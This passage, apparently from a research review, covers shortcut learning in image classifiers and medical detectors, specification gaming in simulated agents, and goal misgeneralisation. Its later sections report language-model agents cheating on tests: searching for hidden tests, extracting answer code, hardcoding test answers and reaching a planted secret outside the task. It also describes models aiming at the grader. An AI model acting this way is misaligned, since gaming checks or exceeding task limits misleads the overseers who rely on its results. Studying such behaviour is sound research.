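Jiang and colleagues got the opposite result partly because they replaced both transformations, as well as matching the damage. Before any matching, at one representative setting of each transformation, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% after blurring and 72% after warping. Blurring also removes fine contours, which Burgert and colleagues count as local shape. In their measurements, a similar blur removed about a third of the shape signal, compared with a fifth for the smoothing filter. Jiang and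 colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the transformations, networks, dataset and features they used.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find further problems with the cue-conflict images. When they asked people to identify the textures, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The usual score also doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When networks could answer with any ImageNet class, on average they named the shape's class in only 4% of the images and the texture's class in 21%.

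Their replacement test presents shape and texture separately, using 20 classes that people can recognise easily from one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the older images. But a test with separate cues measures how well a network can use each cue, and a network that can use both equally well may still follow texture when they conflict. Estimates also vary between studies that use conflicting cues. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Girija, 2026) still treats texture bias as an established flaw of convolutional networks, but measures it at 55% for a ResNet-50.

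Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and say it can contain small shapes. Burgert and colleagues count those small shapes as shape. Both sets of results are consistent with networks relying on small-scale detail more than people do.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed convolutional networks' preference for texture to ImageNet, and their repainting experiment supports this. The stronger claim, that the preference is built into the networks, does not hold up. Texture is also not always a shortcut. Fur, for example, is good evidence of a cat. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, probably because surface patterns help to define classes such as fields and residential areas.

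### Cues that trigger a class without the object

Bird feeders are a clearer case of a spurious feature, since a feeder is not a bird. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such features. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a network predict the class when the object is absent.

The search starts from the last layer of a network, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of 2,048 features. For each class, the researchers found the combinations of weighted features that vary most among its training images. The score of an image x is then a constant plus one contribution from each combination:

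score(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

One combination for "hummingbird" responds to feeders, which are clearly visible in 15% of the class's training images. To see what a combination represents, the researchers started with a plain grey image and changed it step by step to increase the combination's contribution. This works only with a network trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to its input, because the method produces meaningless noise with other networks. If the result showed a feeder and no bird, and the network still labelled it "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder was a candidate spurious feature.

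One researcher inspected ten candidates per class, which took about 13 hours, and a second checked the selections. They agreed on 322 harmful features in 233 classes. For some of these, Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Four networks labelled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some of the feeder photographs even showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class.

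These photographs show that the cue can be sufficient, but not how often it causes errors in practice. For a benchmark called Spurious ImageNet, the researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features and kept only those that at least two of the four networks had misclassified, so the benchmark consists of known hard cases. Performance is measured by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen photograph of the real object a higher score for the class than a randomly chosen photograph of the cue alone. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

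| Network | Training data | Average AUC | AUC after removing the cues' contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained to match images with captions | LAION-2B, about 2 billion images, then ImageNet | 0.879 | 0.884 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection in which bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes, so it contains examples that break the misleading pattern. The much larger LAION-2B collection did not give a better result, although the training method also differed. All of the networks had the problem.

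The last column shows the results of a simple repair that sets each identified cue's contribution to zero whenever it would raise the score. The repair left ImageNet accuracy unchanged for the two ConvNeXt-L networks without caption training. Those networks could therefore have relied a little less on the cues without losing accuracy, as in an underspecified problem. The ResNet-50 lost 0.6 points of accuracy. Some of its additional errors occurred because ignoring the cues conflicts with accuracy in classes such as "puck", where the object is often missing from the cropped test image and the surroundings are the only evidence for the label.

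### Pneumonia detectors that recognise the hospital

Medical researchers can test a model on patients from another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%).

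The researchers trained a convolutional network on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. The table gives the AUC on new patients, which is the probability that the network scores an X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
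| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on pooled data from those sources and 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled score was misleading, so the gap is weak evidence that a shortcut did harm. When a pooled test X-ray from a patient with pneumonia is paired with one from a patient without it, usually one comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, training on both sources brought no clear gain over training on that hospital's data alone. In Indiana, the jointly trained network did better than the two networks trained on a single source, but the uncertainty is large because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

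A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that mark the left or right side of the body helped, but most small regions of an image were enough by themselves. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department correctly in all 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so even a model trained and used in one hospital can learn to predict pneumonia from signs of the department.

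Although the hospital can be recognised, the pneumonia detector might not use this information. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on pooled data | AUC in Indiana |
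|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the rates differed, the better the detector did on patients from the two training hospitals. In Indiana, it did best when the rates were equal. Indiana had few cases, so the differences between its scores are uncertain, but the improvement on the pooled data from the training hospitals is clear, and the hospital cue is the only obvious explanation.

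This is a structural conflict. The lungs alone don't settle the label, so an accurate prediction should combine them with the rate of pneumonia at the hospital. By Bayes' rule,

odds of pneumonia = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the lungs.

With disease rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, a patient's odds of having the disease are about 110 times as high at one hospital as at the other. A detector that ignores the hospital loses this information, so it cannot be the most accurate one on data from the training source. Adding patients in the same proportions would not change the ratio, but making the rates equal would remove the difference, even with the same number of patients.

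Zech and colleagues could show this because they controlled which patients went into the training set. The lower scores when a detector was moved between the NIH and Mount Sinai are harder to interpret. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled these images also marked them as pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Part of the drop in scores may come from these differences in patients and labels.

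### COVID-19 detectors and shortcuts that pass external tests

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so anything that distinguished the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this procedure with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images.

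Detectors trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Performance also dropped sharply when detectors were trained on the Spanish dataset and tested on the first. Using a single region therefore did not remove the problem. The Spanish negatives all came from one hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and a different period.

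A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not explain it. The labels also meant different things, since published X-rays tend to show visible signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They also allowed for chance differences between training runs. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use* reports that the team built and audited hundreds of slightly different models.

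The researchers then looked for the cues behind the predictions. Heat maps showed that the most influential regions sometimes included the lungs, but often included the letters marking left and right, the arrows on published figures or the edges of the image. Heat maps only suggest explanations, so the researchers tested these by editing the images. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, each prediction moved towards the label of the image that had supplied the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image, which imitates a difference in how patients were positioned, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

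Removing the markers would not remove every shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that contrast and sharpness can also act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. Both depend on the equipment and its settings, and both affect the whole image, including the lungs.

If every positive X-ray showed clear signs of the disease, a rule based on the lungs could be as accurate as the detectors' rule based on the collection, and the problem would be underspecified. If some infected patients have normal-looking lungs, only the collection reveals their label, and there is a structural conflict. The Spanish data probably include such patients, because a positive laboratory test doesn't require visible signs. In either case, more images from the same two collections can't help. Developers also can't rebalance the data as Zech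 and colleagues did, because each collection contains only positive or only negative images. They need positive and negative images collected in the same way.

Testing at another hospital can also make a detector look better than it is, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that the difference in positioning between positive and negative images also appeared in both. Some of the performance on the external test may therefore have come from these shortcuts rather than from the lungs.

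Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat with a chest tube. A detector could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

### Surgical ink on skin lesions

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) directly tested the ink example that D'Amour and colleagues discuss. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, they compared a network's results on images with and without gentian violet, the ink that surgeons use to mark the skin. European regulators had approved the network as a medical device. The images showed 130 skin lesions, 107 of them harmless moles and 23 melanomas.

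Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and led it to flag significantly more harmless moles as cancer. Heat maps linked the false alarms to the blue markings. The study included only 23 melanomas, so its estimate of how ink affects the detection of real cancers is less precise. It shows that an approved product can respond to something outside the lesion, which D'Amour and colleagues could not show with the retinal and skin models they trained repeatedly.

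A developer cannot determine by testing the finished network whether it relies on ink because of underspecification or structural conflict. To find out, the developer would have to retrain the network on images without ink and compare the two versions on the original mixture of marked and unmarked images. Good accuracy on unmarked images alone would show only that the network can diagnose without ink.

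## Case reports of simulated agents that exploit their objective

An agent, which is a program that chooses a sequence of actions, usually has no list of correct answers like a classifier's labels. Instead, the designer writes a rule that scores the results of the agent's actions, and training favours whatever scores well. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one, with a reward that depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

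### How search finds a loophole

Most of these agents learn in a simulator, a program that calculates how an artificial world responds to their actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the reward as it acts, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. An evolutionary algorithm instead scores each candidate in a population with a fitness function, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats.

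Both methods try many behaviours and keep those that score well. When Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in 1994, his populations typically had 300 members, of which a fifth survived each generation. A run of 100 generations therefore tested about 24,000 designs. If one random design in 10,000 exploited some flaw in the score, the chance of finding at least one among 24,000 would be

1 − 0.9999^24,000 ≈ 91%.

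An evolutionary algorithm finds loopholes more easily than independent random sampling would, because it copies and improves even designs that exploit a flaw only slightly.

### Creatures that fall over

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of digital evolution experiments, including Sims's. His creatures were made of connected blocks, with a small network controlling the joints, and both the body and the network evolved. To evolve creatures that could move across land, Sims scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

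Taller bodies scored higher because their centres moved farther when they fell. A rigid pole of height h that topples without slipping moves its centre sideways by h/2, which gives an average speed of h/20 over ten seconds. Doubling the height therefore doubles the score, and the pole needs no limbs or control.

Sims fixed the test by letting each creature collapse before scoring began. The simulator ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tall creature could no longer gain speed by falling over.

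Fixing an objective can also create a new way to exploit it. Petr Krcah wanted creatures that jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, but some scored well by being tall towers that stood still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better, still without jumping. They were long poles with a few large blocks on top, and they kicked the foot of the pole into the air while falling head first. The scores alone looked like a great success, and Krcah discovered the problem only by watching the creatures move.

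### Creatures that gain energy from physics errors

Sims also evolved creatures to swim and scored them on their speed through simulated water. His simulator first used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This works well for slow movements but badly for fast ones. For a weight on a frictionless spring, whose energy should stay constant, each step multiplies the energy by

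1 + (2πfΔt)²,

where f is the number of oscillations per second and Δt is the length of the step in seconds. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that oscillates once a second gains 0.4% per step, while one that oscillates ten times a second gains 39%.

Some of the swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and impossible speeds. Creatures evolved for jumping exploited a different error in the collision code. They threw themselves into the air by knocking two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way. Sims corrected the errors, and the published version of his simulator uses a more accurate method that adjusts the length of its steps. The creatures then evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics.

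### The boat that does not finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The intended task was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect racing skill.

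The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. This was more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra points along the way that make a task easier to learn. Such points are safe if they come from a potential, a number Φ(s) that depends only on the current situation s. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the bonus for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

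Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

In a race, Φ could be the distance completed along the course. The boat would gain points for moving forward and lose the same number for moving back, so a full circle would earn nothing.

OpenAI did not report testing a fix. It proposed letting the agent imitate human players, having people judge its behaviour, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. Human judgement can also fail. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was learning to grasp an object but instead hovered between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

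### The program that crashes its opponents

In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Lehman and colleagues report that one entry was an evolved neural network scored on the games it won. Its output could represent very large coordinates, so it could request moves extremely far from the other pieces. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A move a million squares away in both directions would require a board of 10¹² squares, or a terabyte at one byte per square.

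The account does not describe a fix. Limiting the distance between moves would have removed the exploit, as would using opponents that stored only the occupied squares. The network had learned to exploit a weakness in the particular programs it played, and its score was the same whether it won this way or by good play.

### Similarities to shortcuts, and a difference

One of the cases Lehman and colleagues describe is an ordinary spurious correlation. Researchers wanted to evolve networks that learn from experience which objects are food and which are poison, but they had accidentally presented food and poison in alternation. The best networks ignored nearly all information about the objects and simply reversed their last response. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

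Evolution also has an inductive bias. In another experiment, robots with two wheels and two light sensors had to reach a lamp. The researchers expected them to steer towards it, but many spun their way there. Steering required a delicate balance of connection strengths, while a very wide range of strengths produced spinning, so random changes were far more likely to lead to spinning. Spinning was a legitimate solution and more robust than steering, but a loophole can also be easier to reach through random changes. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a flaw in the score is often simpler than doing the task.

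In the boat race, circling scored higher than finishing, whereas the two rules in the cow example scored equally. Further training on the same game could therefore only make the agent circle more efficiently. Better training methods don't help either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so specifying the task correctly matters more as algorithms improve.

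One case that does not fit this description involves GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. When it was used to fix a sorting program, its fitness function counted passed tests, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. A correct sorting program would have passed the same tests, so the objective was incomplete, as in the cow example. An added test that the output contains all the input numbers would have rejected GenProg's repair and accepted a correct program.

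When an exploit does earn more, varying the data may not be enough. Charles Ofria studied programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but copying speeds continued to rise because some programs now randomly switched between performing and skipping the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Programs that copied faster still left more descendants, so the pressure remained until Ofria compared programs with their ancestors during normal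 operation and removed any that were faster.

Exploits that depend on a simulator's errors are also failures to generalise, since they stop working outside the simulator. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, giving programs a better score for lower mechanical stress. The best programs applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number and recorded it as zero. The simulated landing was perfect, but the same force would be disastrous for a real aircraft. Falling over works in the real world, and circling for points would work in any copy of the game, because only the score was wrong in those cases.

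Training on real equipment does not prevent this kind of failure. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to distinguish two signals. It worked perfectly there, but it relied on that chip's manufacturing peculiarities and the laboratory's temperature. These never varied during the experiment, so the evolutionary algorithm could use them as reliably as the laws of electronics.

### How representative the cases are

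The two main collections show that exploits occur in many kinds of system, from simulated animals to games and software, but they can't show how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists and selected 32 of the 90 submissions as "greatest hits". Some of the 32 are unexpected valid solutions or similarities to biology rather than exploits. Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what they selected for, but they did not measure this, and they suggest a survey.

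Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, merged several existing lists and invited readers to submit more cases. The list concentrates on clear hacks and leaves out merely poor solutions. By April 2020 it had about 60 examples. Neither collection records how many experiments ran without an exploit, and both overrepresent memorable stories. But exploits are also underreported, because researchers usually fix a flawed score and publish only the final experiment, so many never reach the literature.

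### Language-model agents and software tests

Evaluators of language-model agents do measure how often these agents exploit their objectives. The agents write code, run tests and revise the code until it passes, so much of the search for a solution takes place during the task. The *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. In at least 16% of the runs that appeared successful, the agent had cheated, for example by searching for hidden test cases.

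METR (2026) later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person needs) that the model completes successfully half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate varied widely, depending mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

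| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The measured rate of cheating depends on the wording of the instructions and on how evaluators look for it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for cheating by an earlier model, OpenAI's o3. On one set of tasks, evaluators first inspected only the runs with suspiciously high scores. When they read every run in the affected groups of tasks, they found far more attempts, including many failed ones that a collection of striking successes would miss.

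Hidden tests can reveal exploits without anyone reading the runs. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. Agents passed the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew with the complexity of the task. In some programs, the features worked separately but not together, a failure the visible tests could not catch. In others, the agent had stored the answers to the visible tests in a table instead of writing code to compute them.

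Difficulty also seems to matter in other evaluations. *EvilGenie* (2025) found test gaming in all three commercial coding agents it examined in detail. Across a wider set of models, those that solved more problems generally cheated less, but the benchmark results don't rule out that better models cheat on harder tasks instead.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on extremely difficult hacking exercises, some possibly unsolvable. The agent had to obtain a secret string from an assigned target, and the researchers planted a second copy in equipment outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to reach the planted copy in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says its training penalises cheating on other tasks, but the two models differ in many ways, so the test does not isolate the effect of the penalty.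 The test also covered only two kinds of planted equipment, and GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the exercise was deliberately impossible.

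## Experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

In the boat race, the score itself was wrong. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, if pursuing that goal earned just as much during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it means that in new situations the agent competently pursues a different goal from the one its designer rewarded.

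Goal misgeneralisation differs from a failure of capability in that the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which moves through a simulated 3D landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The order changes from one episode (one run of the game) to the next. In training, the agent had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they swapped the partner for one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and was repeatedly penalised, even though it could observe its own reward throughout. It did worse than if it had done nothing or moved at random, which would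 usually have earned 0 or 1.

An agent with a misgeneralised goal does badly on the reward it was trained on, but only after the situation changes, whereas an agent that games a faulty score does well on that score.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen suite, which generates levels automatically to test whether agents generalise. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, but in the test levels it was placed randomly within reach.

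The trained agent generally ignored the moved coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and clearing obstacles. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way. Going to the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward in training, and all the agents had learned to go right.

The levels varied widely in layout, which taught the agent to handle new ones. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, and a million more levels from the same generator would not have changed that. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

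An agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of its possible reward in training. In Waterbirds, by comparison, the background did not match the type of bird in 5% of the photographs, and models trained in the standard way still did badly on the rare groups. One plausible reason for the difference is that a large image network can memorise 240 exceptional photographs, whereas CoinRun levels are too varied for an agent to memorise. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so the 2% figure should not be assumed to apply to other problems.

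Even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed it less often than an agent that could not see coins would have, so the coin had a small influence on them.

The CoinRun agent had learned two different shortcuts. Its training method, PPO, trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given position. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, rather than stopping just before it, where the critic's estimates were highest. Although the actor learns from the critic's estimates, it had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value something closer to being at the wall.

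### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze game where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, enlarging the region step by step. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the mouse kept going to the corner until the region was quite large.

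This seems to conflict with the 2% result, since here the cheese's position varied in every maze. But a mouse that heads for the corner probably loses little when the cheese is nearby, because it ends up close to the cheese anyway. A coin placed anywhere in the level can be far from the end. The exceptions therefore have to move the reward far enough to make the wrong goal fail.

In a second maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at random places, so the agent could not rely on a fixed position to find it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to it. The training reward was the same whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects, so the agent learned the wrong goal only if the designer wanted lines.

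Not all agents share this preference for colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually mattered more to these agents than colour. Crosses attracted them most and the colour black least. The two studies used different objects and training set-ups, and either difference could explain the opposite results. A designer could not have predicted from the reward which feature the agents would prefer.

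Brown and Young also show that an agent's training history affects its preferences. Twelve of their agents trained on one goal and the other 96 on two goals in succession. After the second stage, agents still had some preference for features of the first goal, even when those features played no part in the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as redness, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences significantly. Each of the 108 agents had a different history, so the patterns across the whole set are more reliable than a comparison between any two agents, which could also reflect the random seed.

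In keys and chests, the last game in the 2022 experiments, the wrong goal is a useful step towards the right one, unlike in the earlier games. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was always useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

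Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why agents learn the wrong goal. It may depend on simpler features ("right" is simpler than "coin"), and it may give more frequent feedback (keys turn up more often than opened chests). The first reason fits a theory in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which predicts that training moves from simple policies with a large shortfall in reward to complex ones with a small shortfall. The paper confirms this sequence in a small grid world. If a simple policy already collects all the reward, as "move right" did in CoinRun, no shortfall remains to drive training towards a more complex policy.

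### Failures with other causes

Sometimes the training data do contain what the agent needs to tell the goals apart. In one of the grid worlds built by Shah and colleagues, the agent gets a reward of +1 for an apple, −1 for colliding with a monster, and nothing for a shield, which destroys a monster on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes saw monsters almost all the time. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone, even though only apples had earned it rewards in training. Always preferring shields would have worked well in the short episodes, and that was enough for the agent to learn the wrong goal.

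An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The game and the reward were the same as before, but the longer episodes included stretches without monsters.

An agent can also cause the change in its own situation. In another grid world, the agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first it chopped so badly that any improvement at chopping brought more reward. Then it became good enough to strip most of its worlds bare, and it earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some trees standing. In versions where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent drove them extinct, and no later learning could bring them back.

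The problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables. Asking at least one question had been correct in all ten examples.

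### When behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

One objection is that the CoinRun agent may not have a goal at all. A program that presses the right arrow key and jumps at obstacles would do much of what the agent does, and nobody would say it wants anything. Another is that several goals fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues accept this second point, and they used a permeable wall to rule out one alternative, "go to the wall".

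For the first point they offer a formal test, which compares two explanations of a path τ through an environment. Under one, the path comes from an agent that is trying to reach some unknown goal R. Under the other, it comes from a device, which responds to each situation by a fixed rule and has no goal. The probability of the path under the first explanation is an average over all the possible goals,

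p_agent(τ) = Σ η(R) × p(τ | R),

where η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand. The probability under the second is the same kind of average over rules. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths there, the agent explanation gives the higher probability.

They worked this out for four kinds of path in a grid world. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean the explanation fits better.

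| Path | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies the misdirected path as an agent's and the stuck path as a device's. However, it requires a list of possible goals and an estimate of how plausible each one is, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments. Nobody has a comparable figure for CoinRun, where the behaviour could still be described as a habit of moving right.

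Shah and colleagues avoid the calculation. They say a model has misgeneralised its goal if, in the new setting, it performs some other task well and could perform the intended one after a little extra training or prompting. They treat a goal as a description of the model's behaviour, to be judged by how well it predicts what the model will do next. The model doesn't have to represent the goal internally or desire anything.

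Brown and Young put this to a test. For each agent they gave every object a score, and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The 24 objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had met in training, and they formed 276 pairs. The researchers gave each object a score, fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of those pairs. The scores are therefore a useful summary of how these agents behave, even though the 108 agents had trained with only one object in the maze at a time and the objective had not required their choices to be consistent. This result does not show that the network contains anything like a goal, because a network that simply reacts more strongly to some shapes than to others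 would also produce a consistent ranking.

### Language models that aim at the grader

When a language model learns to write code by reinforcement learning, its reward comes from an automated grader that scores its answers, for instance by running tests. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to do the task and a model that tries to satisfy the grader will give the same answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call trying to satisfy the grader reward-seeking and compare it to running right in CoinRun. They measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

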